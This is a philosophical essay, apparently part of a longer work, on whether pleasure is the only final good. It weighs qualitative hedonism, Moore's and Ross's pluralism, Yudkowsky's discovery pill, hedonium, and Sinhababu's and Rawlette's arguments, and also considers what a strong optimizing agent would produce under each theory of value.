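Trumping has its own problems. If we order experiences from the most bodily to the most intellectual, with only a small difference between neighbours, then at some point a small difference must make an infinite difference in value, which Crisp finds puzzling. He also shows that a pleasure is "higher" only relative to another. He would not trade the taste of his favourite cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, or the pleasure of reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. He still accepts that some pleasures trump others, and would choose the pleasure of reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of gentle massage.

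The difference matters for a powerful agent. If higher pleasures only count for more, the agent should switch to lower pleasures once it can produce enough more of them with the same resources. If higher pleasures trump lower ones, it should never switch, because even a small addition of higher pleasure is better than any amount of lower pleasure. Crisp doesn't expect this to lead to neglect of the body, because people need physical comfort before they can pursue higher pleasures. His reason depends on human needs, and may not hold for artificial minds designed without them.

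### The dilemma

T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley, Sidgwick and Moore all argued that a hedonist can't consistently rank pleasures by quality as well as quantity. Suppose Mill says that an hour of poetry is better than an hour of some more intense bodily pleasure, and we ask him why. If he answers that the poetry is more pleasant, higher quality just means more pleasure, and a large enough amount of the bodily pleasure should outweigh the poetry. If he answers that the poetry is nobler, then nobility adds value and pleasure is not the only thing that matters. Bradley says that a hedonist who looks outside pleasure for a ranking has "thrown over Hedonism altogether" (quoted in Fletcher 2008, *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*).

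Moore supports the argument by comparing pleasure to colour. Every colour is red, blue or some other particular colour, but if colour were the only thing good as an end, we would have no reason to prefer red to blue, since both are equally colours. In the same way, he thinks, "pleasant" must name one quality that all pleasant things share, and one thing can be pleasanter than another only by having more of it.

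Moore also considers what Mill calls a sensual indulgence, which consists of an excitement of the senses and the pleasure it causes. If Mill ranks it below another experience that contains just as much pleasure, he must think worse of the excitement, which is not itself pleasure. Mill's proof in chapter 4 adds a difficulty because it equates thinking something desirable with thinking it pleasant. Moore argues that the judges' preference for poetry can therefore show only that they find it more pleasant. Moore praises Sidgwick for seeing that he had to choose between hedonism and differences in the quality of pleasures, and Sidgwick kept hedonism.

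### What has value and what determines how much

Fletcher argues that Bradley and Moore confuse the question of which things have final value with the question of what determines how much value they have. A wine shop sells only wine, even though a wine's age and region affect its price. A hedonist can likewise say that only pleasures have final value, while other features determine how much value each pleasure has.

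Fletcher compares the pleasure of reading Plato with the pleasure of skimming stones, giving each a duration of 20 and an intensity of 10. He says that a pleasure's value depends on its intensity, duration and quality, without saying how they combine. The simplest way is to multiply them:

value = intensity × duration × quality

If skimming stones and reading Plato each give 200 units of pleasure, and their qualities are 1 and 3, multiplying quantity by quality makes the pleasures worth 200 and 600. An activity that nobody enjoys is worth nothing, as in Smart's algebra for Mill. Qualitative hedonism is consistent because it doesn't add a separate value for understanding Plato, which a pluralist would. The formula gives higher pleasures more weight, but enough lower pleasure can still outweigh them. To rule that out, Mill would have to compare the higher pleasures first and use the lower ones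 only to break ties.

Crisp defends Mill slightly differently. On his reading, higher pleasures are better only because they are more enjoyable, but how enjoyable a pleasure is depends on its nature as well as its length and intensity. If someone asks why a noble pleasure should be more valuable, Mill can answer that it just is. Bentham has to say the same about intense pleasures, since any theory of what is good has to leave something unexplained. Riley, in *Is Qualitative Hedonism Incoherent?*, also defends a version of Mill's view that he says relies on no standard except pleasure.

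Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, rejects the assumption behind Moore's comparison with colour. He says that very different feelings can count as pleasures, and that no single feeling is common to them all. If he is right, a hedonist doesn't have to rank pleasures by how much of one feeling they contain. In *Mill, Moore, and the consistency of qualified hedonism* (2012), Feldman argues that philosophers usually define hedonism so badly that it is pointless to ask whether its different versions are consistent. Fletcher, in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, thinks that Moore misunderstood Mill because he didn't notice how unusual his own conception of intrinsic value was.

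These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but they don't give a reason to believe that quality matters. Fletcher thinks it is easy to see why a longer or more intense pleasure is better, while quality remains "somewhat mysterious". Getting the answer we want about Plato isn't enough to show that quality matters. Crisp has a similar doubt about his own defence of Mill. If nobility can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, why can't it give some value to an experience that nobody enjoys? Mill insists that it can't, but Crisp thinks Mill's view is too narrow.

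### Feldman's adjusted hedonism

Feldman has also developed versions of hedonism in which a pleasure's value depends on what the pleasure is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of them. In *truth-adjusted* hedonism, the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether its object is true. If two people are equally delighted that their partners love them, but only one of them is right, that person's pleasure is worth more, even if both feel exactly the same. In *desert-adjusted* hedonism, the value depends partly on whether the object deserves the pleasure. Delight at a friend's recovery can be worth more than equal delight at a stranger's injury.

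A review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares these adjustments to Mill's ranking of cultured pleasures. Feldman replies to Moore that everything with basic value in his own theories is still a pleasure. This is the wine-shop answer, and it shows that his theories are consistent. But truth and worth now affect how good a life is, and pluralists care about both. Someone who adopts both adjustments will agree with a pluralist about many cases where other hedonists would not.

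### Pleasures as activities

Mill may have used "pleasure" to mean activities as well as feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that a "pleasure" can be a mental state or an activity, as when someone says surfing is her greatest pleasure. Mill writes that the judges prefer the "manner of existence which employs their higher faculties", which sounds like a preference for activities. But under hedonism, activities are valuable only as a means to pleasant mental states.

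According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mill's Progressive Principles*, David Brink gives a "perfectionist" reading of Mill's conception of happiness, in which a good life means developing and using our characteristic human capacities. This reading fits the passage on dignity, since a person who refuses to become a fool wants to keep using their mind, but it fits poorly with Mill's statement that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Brink doesn't claim that his case is conclusive. He thinks Mill appears to hold three views of happiness, based on pleasure, desire satisfaction and perfection, and that perhaps no reading can make Mill entirely consistent.

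If Brink is right, Mill escapes the dilemma by giving up hedonism and accepting that using our higher capacities is good in itself. Whether this makes him a pluralist depends on whether he thinks pleasure is also good in itself, or good only as part of using those capacities.

### What an optimizer would do about quality

The quality of a pleasure might depend on how it feels, on the faculties a person uses in having it, or on the truth and worth of its object. In ordinary life these usually go together. Someone who enjoys talking to a friend has a certain kind of feeling, uses sympathy and imagination, and really has a friend. An agent capable of strong optimization could produce some of these without the others, so it would matter which of them the hedonist thinks determines quality.

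Suppose that the agent can use the same resources in three ways. It can produce 100,000 units of pleasure directly. It can create solitary minds that think about imaginary people and invented puzzles, with 1,000 units of pleasure between them. Or it can support friends and scientists in a shared world, who get 100 units. Give a quality of 10 to any pleasure that meets the hedonist's standard and a quality of 0 to any that doesn't. Suppose also that direct production can copy the best feelings. The total values are then:

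| Quality depends on | Direct pleasure | Solitary thinkers | Friends and scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the pleasure feels | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The faculties used | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The truth and worth of its object | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the quality of a pleasure is a matter of feeling, the agent can produce the feeling of understanding a proof without a proof, or the warmth of friendship without a friend. If quality depends on the faculties used, the agent has to build minds that really think. The agent has to provide real friendships and real knowledge, as a pluralist would ask, only if the quality of a pleasure depends on the truth and worth of its object.

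The result depends heavily on the zeros. Mill thinks lower pleasures are worth less than higher ones, but still worth something. If a pleasure that fails the standard has a quality of 1, direct pleasure is worth 100,000 in the second and third rows, and wins both. To protect friendship and knowledge, a qualitative hedonist has to say either that higher pleasures outweigh any amount of lower pleasure or that lower pleasures have no value. Otherwise, friendship and knowledge lose out once direct pleasure takes few enough resources to produce.

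### Whether higher pleasures feel different

Mill believed that pleasures differ in kind. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, argue that neuroscience counts against a difference in the pleasantness itself. Crisp had defended higher pleasures in his guidebook, and Kringelbach is a neuroscientist. They start from the view that pleasure is a feeling, and ask whether there might be two such feelings, a higher pleasantness and a lower one. If there were, we might expect very different brain activity to underlie them.

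Crisp and Kringelbach compare two hypotheses. On the "bolt-on" view, all pleasant experiences become pleasant in the same way, through accompanying activity in a shared pleasure circuit or set of circuits. On the "dissimilarity" view, different pleasures have different circuits. The main evidence is Kringelbach and Kent Berridge's review of brain-imaging research. Food, sex, addictive drugs, loved ones, music and art can all produce strikingly similar patterns of activity in a network that includes parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and deeper structures such as the nucleus accumbens. Crisp and Kringelbach conclude that the research currently favours the bolt-on view.

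They add two arguments from evolution. Natural selection tends to reuse what already exists, so it probably adapted the circuits for food and sex instead of building new ones for music and mathematics. A shared system would also make decisions easier, because an animal choosing between playing and looking for food can compare the two more efficiently if its brain represents both rewards in a common currency. They also appeal to their own experience. The pleasure they take in drinking lemonade seems to them almost exactly the same as the pleasure they take in listening to an opera, even though the activities are very different.

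This is reasonable evidence against a special feeling of higher pleasantness, but it is indirect. Two pleasures can activate many of the same regions and still differ in ways that brain imaging doesn't detect. Crisp and Kringelbach admit that thinking might combine with activity in the pleasure circuits to produce a different kind of experience. They think this is unlikely, because it would need extra brain mechanisms, and there is no obvious reason for these to have evolved. But they also say that people are not very good at introspection and that evidence for higher pleasures may still emerge.

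If they are right, a hedonist can't find quality in the feeling of pleasantness, and the first row of the table reduces to Bentham's view. The other two rows are unaffected. Even if brain scans showed that a person enjoys a real friendship and an imaginary one in exactly the same way, that wouldn't show that the two pleasures are equally valuable.

### Faculties, truth and worth

A standard based on faculties excludes bare stimulation, but it may not exclude much else. Mill's higher pleasures include those of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments. An agent might satisfy this standard with a mind that solved easy puzzles forever and felt compassion for people who didn't exist. Mill could demand more difficult and varied thinking, but a standard based only on the use of faculties would give him no reason to require that the thinker's beliefs be true or that anyone else exist.

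Requiring pleasures to have true objects isn't enough either, because a mind could take enormous pleasure in an endless series of correct sums. To rule this out, the hedonist has to say which objects are worth enjoying, and how much. The hedonist then faces much the same problem that Sidgwick raised for pluralists, the lack of a common standard.

This kind of hedonism still differs from pluralism when the pleasure is missing, as it was during Mill's crisis. An agent that multiplied pleasure by the worth of its object would let a joyless friendship end unless it could make the friends enjoy it again or the friendship did some good elsewhere. A pluralist agent would still have a reason to keep it.

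## The pluralist case that pleasure is one good among several

Moore, like Smart, thought hedonists mostly give good advice. He says in *Principia Ethica* that they generally recommend conduct very similar to what he would recommend, and that he objects only to their reasons. People can reach a correct conclusion by bad reasoning, so he doesn't count the agreement as evidence for hedonism. He takes the same view of Sidgwick's claim that common sense praises things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce.

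### Criterion and end

Moore argues that if Sidgwick's claim were true, pleasure would be a good *criterion* of right action, because whatever produced the most pleasure would also produce the most good. But a criterion is only a sign. A tree's rings are a criterion of its age, but being old doesn't consist in having rings. Likewise, the most pleasant outcome might be best only because, "under actual conditions", it also contains the most of other goods.

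Moore admits that this would be a strange coincidence. He replies that it may have some other explanation, though he doesn't offer one, and that we should accept it even unexplained if we can see directly that pleasure is not the only good. Hedonists have an advantage here because their theory predicts the match. Moore therefore needs a convincing way to judge directly what is good in itself.

### Pleasure on its own

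Moore's method is the isolation test, in which we imagine a thing existing by itself and ask how good it would be. Sidgwick had applied this test to knowledge and freedom by considering them apart from the consciousness that accompanies them. Moore complains that Sidgwick never applied it to pleasure.

Moore begins with a passage from Plato's *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a lifetime of the greatest pleasures without intelligence, memory or true belief. In such a life, Protarchus would not remember past pleasures or know that he was feeling pleasure now. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer. Moore concludes that we value being conscious of pleasure, not pleasure by itself. He admits that this is only a weak objection to hedonism, since most hedonists already meant conscious pleasure.

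Moore then considers the consciousness of pleasure in isolation too. He imagines a mind conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of the fact that it is conscious. He thinks nobody could find this consciousness very desirable, however much of it there was.

A hedonist can disagree, and the test cannot settle the disagreement because it relies on each person's judgement of an unfamiliar case. Moore asks readers to compare an extremely beautiful world with a heap of filth, supposing that no human being could ever see either. He thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist, whereas Sidgwick thinks nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty that no one could contemplate.

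### Organic unities

Moore has another objection to Sidgwick that doesn't depend on Moore's view of isolated pleasure. Suppose that enjoying something beautiful is valuable, and that contemplating it without enjoyment is worthless. Sidgwick assumes that all the value then lies in the enjoyment. Moore replies that the value may belong only to the combination of contemplation and enjoyment.

G. E. Moore calls a whole an organic whole, or organic unity, when its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, is being conscious of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness can't have much value by itself either, since it is also part of experiences that are worth little or nothing. But being conscious of something beautiful is very valuable. If the object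 and the consciousness are worth 1 each, the whole might be worth 100 rather than 2.

Moore also distinguishes the parts of a good thing from the means to it. A means can be replaced without loss by anything else that produces the same result, but if we remove a part, the good thing no longer exists. For a hedonist, a friend's company is a means to pleasure, so electrodes that produced the same pleasure could replace it. If the good is *enjoying a friend's company*, the friend is part of it, and no technology could provide it without the friend.

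This is a useful reply to Sidgwick, but it shows only that his argument is invalid. Moore still has to persuade people that a particular whole has the extra value. A pluralist can also easily use the principle to protect almost any judgement, by assigning extra value to whatever combination seems good. Some philosophers reject the principle itself, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

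### Ross's two worlds

Ross argues for pluralism by comparing two worlds that contain equal amounts of pleasure. Everyone in one is thoroughly virtuous, and everyone in the other is highly vicious. Ross thinks the virtuous world is plainly better, so virtue must have some value of its own. In a second comparison, which Heathwood also quotes, two worlds contain equal virtue, but one has widespread pleasure and the other widespread pain. Ross uses this comparison to show that pleasure is good as well.

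In ordinary life, honest and kind people usually make others happier, so if we prefer an honest town to a corrupt one, we might be responding to the honesty, the happiness or both. We can't find out which by looking at more towns that are both honest and happy. Ross gives both worlds the same amount of pleasure, so a hedonist has no reason to prefer either. In terms of the earlier sum *h* + *k*, the happiness *h* is equal in both worlds, so any difference in value must come from *k*.

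A hedonist can object that virtuous people would produce more pleasure, so the two worlds wouldn't be equally pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives Ross's answer that some pain has natural causes, so we can suppose the virtuous world has enough extra disease to cancel out the extra pleasure. The hedonist might then say that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure. Ross could respond by making the pleasure equal over the whole history of both worlds. But readers might not manage to imagine that, because after a lifetime of seeing cruelty cause misery, they may still half expect the vicious world to turn out worse.

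Even if the comparison works, it shows only that virtue has some final value, possibly very little. It also concerns how good a world is, not how well anybody's life goes. Heathwood thinks such arguments are weaker when they are about what benefits a person. Many people share Peter Railton's view that what is good for someone must appeal to them in some way, at least if they are rational and aware, but we don't have a similar intuition about what makes a world good.

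### Why good things are usually pleasant

Pluralists can explain Moore's coincidence by saying that friendship and knowledge give us pleasure partly because we already see them as good. This reverses the hedonist's account, in which we value them because they give us pleasure.

Many pleasures are about something. Thomas Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, calls these *intentional* pleasures and gives the example of being pleased that a friend got a promotion. Someone who didn't care about the friend would probably not enjoy the news. Hurka also points out that people usually feel some pleasure when they know they have got what they wanted, even if they wanted something other than pleasure. So people who want knowledge or friendship for its own sake will usually enjoy having it.

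Hurka's own theory gives pluralists another reason to encourage such enjoyment. If knowledge and other people's happiness are good, then taking pleasure in them for their own sakes is also good and part of being virtuous. A pluralist can therefore value a person's delight in a friend's success both as a pleasure and as the right attitude to the friend.

Mill could accept much of this psychology and still trace people's love of virtue to its past association with pleasure, so the reversed account doesn't prove pluralism. But it lets pluralists explain why the two views agree in ordinary life, instead of treating the agreement as a coincidence.

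The explanation has limits. A warm bath is pleasant whether or not we think it has any deeper worth, and Moore himself says that we don't always approve of what we enjoy. Pleasure also depends on what people believe, so falsely believing that they have respect or friendship can give them the same pleasure as having it. Hurka imagines a person who enjoys believing that his co-workers respect him while they ridicule him behind his back.

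### The discovery pill

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy of the real thing. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

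This is a harder choice than Ross's. Ross gives both worlds the same pleasure, so if virtue has even slight value, the virtuous world is better. Yudkowsky has to believe that real discovery is worth more than the extra pleasure he gives up.

Yudkowsky also answers a common argument for hedonism, that our choices tend to make us happy, so happiness must be why we make them. He replies that something can follow from an action without being the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he will feel less pain, but that may not be his most important reason. He values being free of the headache both for itself and as a means to something else. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that nothing else matters in any of our decisions, not just that happiness matters in all of them or matters most.

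Yudkowsky adds that if happiness were our only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain why we care about other people as more than a source of our own warm feelings. This is an argument against the view that everyone seeks only their own happiness. Sidgwick, who wanted to promote everyone's happiness, could accept the argument.

A hedonist might also refuse the pill if taking it would stop research that prevents suffering. Yudkowsky has a different objection. He wouldn't enter a convincing simulation, even if he could take another pill to forget it was a simulation. He also cares whether people bring about their future by their own efforts or whether an unseen "puppet master" controls it, even if they feel exactly the same either way.

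### Combined goods and plain lists

Yudkowsky thinks real discoveries and works of art are good only if someone enjoys them. In his view, a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them has no value as an end. Here he disagrees with Moore, who preferred a beautiful world that nobody could see to an ugly one. For Yudkowsky, a discovery has its full value only when it is real and someone takes joy in it.

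On this hybrid view, a good has both an objective part, such as a real discovery, and a subjective part, such as someone's joy in it. Similarly, Heathwood reports that at the end of the *Philebus*, Socrates and Protarchus agree that neither pleasure nor knowledge is enough alone, and that the best life combines them with other goods.

Ross counts four things as good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. He thinks that anything else good in itself is one of these or a combination of them. For example, he doesn't list the enjoyment of art separately because he considers it a blend of pleasure and insight into the object.

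A plain list of goods and a hybrid view can give different answers about the pill. Suppose a discovery is worth 100 as knowledge and gives its discoverer 10 units of pleasure, making 110 in all. If the plain list adds pleasure to knowledge, a pill that gives 111 units of pleasure is better than the discovery. Suppose the hybrid view also values the enjoyed discovery at 110, but counts pleasure in an imaginary discovery at a tenth of its amount. The pill must then give more than 1,100 units to be better. If such pleasure counts for nothing, no pill is strong enough. Yudkowsky says that *full* value needs both parts, which doesn't settle how much value is left when one is missing.

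The views also differ on a scientist who makes a great discovery while too depressed to enjoy it. On the plain list, the discovery keeps all its value as knowledge, while on a strict hybrid view it has value only for what it leads to. The hybrid view fits Railton's idea that a good must appeal to the person who has it, but it seems harsh to say that the scientist has achieved nothing worthwhile in itself.

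A strict hybrid view can give nearly the same answers as Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism. Both can assign little value to pleasure in an imaginary discovery and none to a real discovery that nobody enjoys. They differ because Feldman locates the value in the pleasure, with the amount depending on truth, while a hybrid theorist locates it in the enjoyed discovery as a whole.

### Weighing goods without a common standard

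Sidgwick's strongest challenge to pluralists is that they have no common standard, and Moore's arguments don't answer it. Suppose a scientist can spend the next year on an important problem or with a dying friend. A hedonist will find it hard to predict how much happiness each choice would produce, but knows what to compare. A pluralist must also compare knowledge with friendship, and neither is measured in units of the other.

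Ross ranks virtue first, knowledge second and pleasure last, and thinks it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". Skelton (2024) explains in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that this makes virtue and pleasure comparable without a common unit. But it also implies, implausibly, that a world full of pain would be better than a world full of pleasure if its people were very slightly more virtuous.

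Ross argues for the ranking by pointing out that we often think we have a duty to become morally better, but rarely think we have a duty to get pleasure for ourselves. Skelton replies that even if we have no duty to get pleasure for ourselves, it doesn't follow that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure. Ross also ranked knowledge above pleasure but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only when it fulfils a desire for knowledge, which he considered virtuous.

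Ross is more flexible about duties than about goods. He thinks keeping a promise usually matters more than doing a little extra good, but that we should break it if enough is at stake. There is no formula for deciding when, so we have to judge each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he should have treated goods the same way. This would avoid the extreme results of his ranking, but Sidgwick could repeat his complaint, because two sensible people may judge the same case differently.

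Hurka gives two reasons not to treat the complaint as decisive. The first is that unity is a virtue in a theory but can't justify ignoring values that seem compelling. The second is that hedonists also face difficult comparisons. They must decide whether a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good, and whether to relieve one person's intense pain or two people's pains of just over half the intensity. They can't settle these questions just by holding that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. Pluralists, however, face similar questions about pleasure and pain, and must also compare pleasure with other goods.

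Hurka also shows how pluralists can reduce the number of separate standards. Knowledge and achievement both involve a match between a mind and the world, since in knowledge a belief matches the world and in achievement a person makes the world match a goal. Many writers think knowledge is more valuable when it covers more of the world and explains many other facts. They value an achievement more when its goal extends over more time and more people and requires meeting many smaller goals along the way. These similarities could help a pluralist compare a discovery with a political reform, but they don't help much in comparing either with pleasure.

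Heathwood considers a more radical version of the challenge, that different goods can't be compared at all. If you got some enjoyment and some understanding yesterday, it seems meaningless to ask which you got more of, just as it's meaningless to ask whether the Earth's speed is greater than its size. But a pluralist can compare how *valuable* two things are without comparing their amounts. Understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. If so, some pleasures and some pieces of knowledge can be compared in value.

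Some pluralists think that friendship has a different kind of value from other goods, and that no amount of another good fully makes up for losing it. Heathwood calls this radical pluralism. It may explain why someone can reasonably regret missing a philosophical discussion even when a day at the beach was the better choice. But if the different kinds of value can't be compared, some choices may have no best option. In those cases, a radical pluralist can say that either option is permissible, or accept that neither is justified.

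Sidgwick might also ask why a pluralist's list contains these goods and not others. If the pluralist answers that these goods all share a feature that makes them good, the theory becomes monist, because one feature now explains all value. If the pluralist has no answer, the list looks arbitrary. Heathwood points out that a hedonist may find it just as hard to explain why pleasure is the only good.

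These replies show that pluralists can make some comparisons, but they don't provide an exchange rate between goods. The lollipop example is easy because one good is trivial and the other is important. It doesn't settle how much pleasure would make up for losing a close friendship, or whether a million people should give up their friendships for a much greater pleasure. Two pluralists could accept the same list of goods, agree that all of them are comparable, and still give opposite answers.

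## Hedonists who accept a world made only of pleasure

Some hedonists accept that their theory favours a world of pleasure and nothing else, and think this would be a good world. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Neil Sinhababu imagines future botanists who modify plants to have the neural activity that accompanies pleasure in humans. The plants need few resources, so the botanists can cover lifeless planets with them. Sinhababu thinks everyone should hope for this and take pride in helping to bring it about.

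Like hedonium around lifeless stars, these plants would displace nothing, so many pluralists could welcome them too. But Sinhababu counts equal amounts of pleasure equally, whoever feels them. If the plants could turn the resources of an inhabited planet into far more pleasure than its people enjoy, his principle would favour the plants there too.

### What optimized pleasure would be like

Hedonists often complain that their critics imagine such pleasure poorly. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) supposes that utilitronium, another name for hedonium, would feel more sublime than any sexual pleasure. It then asks whether it is so outrageous to see the whole history of life as a series of steps towards utilitronium.

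The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar complaint in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), although he isn't a hedonist. He objects to people who think of hedonium as "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". He says anyone who could feel the best possible pleasure would find it boundless and breathtaking, full of laughter, victory and love, and he calls casual scorn for it foolish.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses hedonium as bland, and a pluralist who accepts it should value hedonium more. But a better description of the feeling of love doesn't answer the pluralist's objection that the other person is missing, because the feeling can be magnificent even when there is nobody to love.

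### The two piles of banknotes

A hedonist who doubts that there are objective moral facts can still argue that people who reject hedonium misunderstand what they want. Suppose Jack must choose between a pile of 1,000 one-dollar bills and a smaller pile of 50 hundred-dollar bills. He is too far away to read the denominations, so he picks the bigger pile and gets $1,000 instead of $5,000. He wanted the most money and used size as a sign of it. If he had grown up in a country that printed only one-dollar bills, he might struggle to understand his mistake.

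On this argument, variety and human company are like the size of the pile. They have accompanied happiness for so long that people mistake them for what they want. Suppose you could spend either five seconds at a beach and then five at a waterfall, or ten seconds at the beach, with every second equally pleasant. If the change of scene sounds better, you are probably imagining a little extra excitement when the waterfall appears, which the example has already counted. Once you correct for this, the hedonist says, the two are equally good. The hedonist applies the same correction to a whole life and concludes that staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss is better than an ordinary, fairly happy life.

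This is a fair warning, since someone who imagines being bored by hedonium isn't imagining hedonium. But the analogy assumes that only pleasure has value, which is what the hedonist has to prove. Jack already agrees that he wants the most money, and he can count it. Yudkowsky accepted that a pill might give him more joy than a real discovery and still refused it, so his refusal didn't come from underestimating the pleasure.

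The hedonist can also try to prove this by arguing that people prefer one situation to another because of some difference between them, and that a complete description of everyone's experiences is a complete description of reality. The hedonist concludes that nothing can matter except how good each experience is, and that the value of a world is the sum of these amounts. Many pluralists will reject the claim that experiences make up the whole of reality. Even if it were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A list of every letter in a novel, in order, describes the text completely, but the merit of the novel isn't the sum of the merits of its letters. Moore thought the most valuable things were wholes of this kind.

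### Learning that pleasure is good by feeling it

A more ambitious argument starts from how we know that pleasure is good. When you look at a tomato, you can be wrong about its colour, but it is hard to see how you could be wrong about the red in your own experience. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge *direct acquaintance*. Some hedonists think that we know the goodness of pleasure in the same way, just by feeling it. Carlsmith sets out their argument in three steps:

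1. We have a special kind of access to the value of pleasure, which we don't have to the value of anything else.
2. This access escapes the usual doubts about whether anyone can know objective values.
3. So we have good grounds to believe in objective value, but only in the value of pleasure.

The argument is about where a belief comes from, not how strongly anyone holds it. You may be as sure that freedom is good as you are that a hot bath is good, but you don't feel freedom's value the way you feel the bath's pleasure.

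Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, develops the idea in terms of reliability:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

*Phenomenal introspection* means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. It has a good record on ordinary questions, such as how loud a sound seems. If 95.4 per cent of the beliefs a process produces are true, and we know nothing else about one of them, we should give it a 95.4 per cent chance of being true. Sinhababu extends introspection to value, as Galileo pointed at Jupiter a telescope that worked for distant things on Earth. He argues that attending to pleasure reveals that it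 is good, just as attending to the experience of a lemon's yellow reveals that it is bright. If other people have the same experience of pleasure, theirs must be good too.

Step 3 is about processes that don't need true moral beliefs to start from. This excludes taking moral advice, which is only as reliable as the adviser. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu supports this step with the history of moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Many societies have thought genocide right. When people disagree about an objective fact, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error, and whatever process produces most moral beliefs must be unreliable. Sinhababu also appeals to debunking explanations, which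 account for people's moral beliefs without assuming they are true.

He admits that hedonism will still feel wrong, even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same after we learn the truth. So he wouldn't count our dislike of a world of pleasure plants as evidence against hedonism.

But introspection doesn't lead everyone to the same belief. MichaelStJules (2022), in a comment on *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, points out that some people don't believe that pleasure is good, including tranquilists, who think it is worth having only as relief from craving or suffering. When people think a pleasure is bad, Sinhababu blames processes other than introspection, such as guilt about sex. He could say something similar about tranquilists, but he would need evidence, besides the fact that they disagree with him, that they are introspecting badly.

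The argument also seems to need the felt-quality theory of pleasure, the view that pleasure is a way an experience feels. Feldman denies that pleasures share any one feeling and thinks pleasure is an attitude. Sinhababu replies that some experiences still feel good, whatever we call them. If they feel good in several fundamentally different ways, he says, introspection reveals several kinds of goodness, all of them in pleasures.

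### Goodness by definition

Sinhababu thinks that people could discover that goodness is pleasure, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), thinks that it is true by definition. Her view, *analytic hedonism*, has two main premises:

1. Pleasure has a distinctive feel, and we know what it is by having it.
2. This feel is what "good in itself" means, because it is where we get the concept.

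If both are true, pleasure is good in itself by definition, and nothing that lacks that feel can be good in itself. Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as good and bad. She concludes that some facts about experience are also facts about value. As Carlsmith explains her view, we are mistaken when we find value in other things, because we are attributing the goodness of our feelings to the outside world, much as we attribute the redness of our experience to the tomato.

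Moore argued against every definition of this kind. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether pleasure is pleasant, yet people can sensibly ask the first question. Rawlette replies that they can because "good" has several senses. A torturer's pleasure comes from a terrible disposition, so it is not good all things considered. But someone who says that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way has probably misunderstood the words.

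This is a reasonable reply about pleasure. But Rawlette's definition also implies that calling knowledge good in itself, apart from any feeling, is a contradiction. Ross said knowledge was good in this way, and Sidgwick, a hedonist, understood the claim well enough to argue against it at length. The claim looks like an ordinary one that might be true or false.

### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith is willing to grant that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we are directly acquainted with it, but he denies that this shows that pleasure is good. "Pleasure feels good" describes an experience, whereas "pleasure is good" means that we have reason to promote it. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value, can agree that pleasure feels good and still deny that it is good.

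Many philosophers think that value is something over and above the natural world. Carlsmith uses "natural" broadly, to cover every fact about how things are, including what experiences are like. If these philosophers are right, acquaintance with pleasure is only acquaintance with another natural thing. Suppose this extra goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of pleasure. Pleasure would feel the same, and we would still believe it was good. The hedonist could say that we also detect the extra goodness by intuition, but then pluralists can claim to detect the value of freedom in the same way.

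Other philosophers think goodness is itself a natural property. If it is the same property as pleasantness, we are certainly acquainted with it, but we would still need a reason to believe they are the same, and feeling pleasure doesn't give us one. Rawlette's second premise is a theory about where a concept comes from and what it means, and she has to argue for it like any other theory.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the example of Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a great discovery and has a loving family. She has refused in writing to let anyone put her in a machine that would give her a somewhat more pleasant simulated life. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell sees this and judges that Allan has wronged her by overriding her choice. He also judges that the pleasure of his own hot bath is good.

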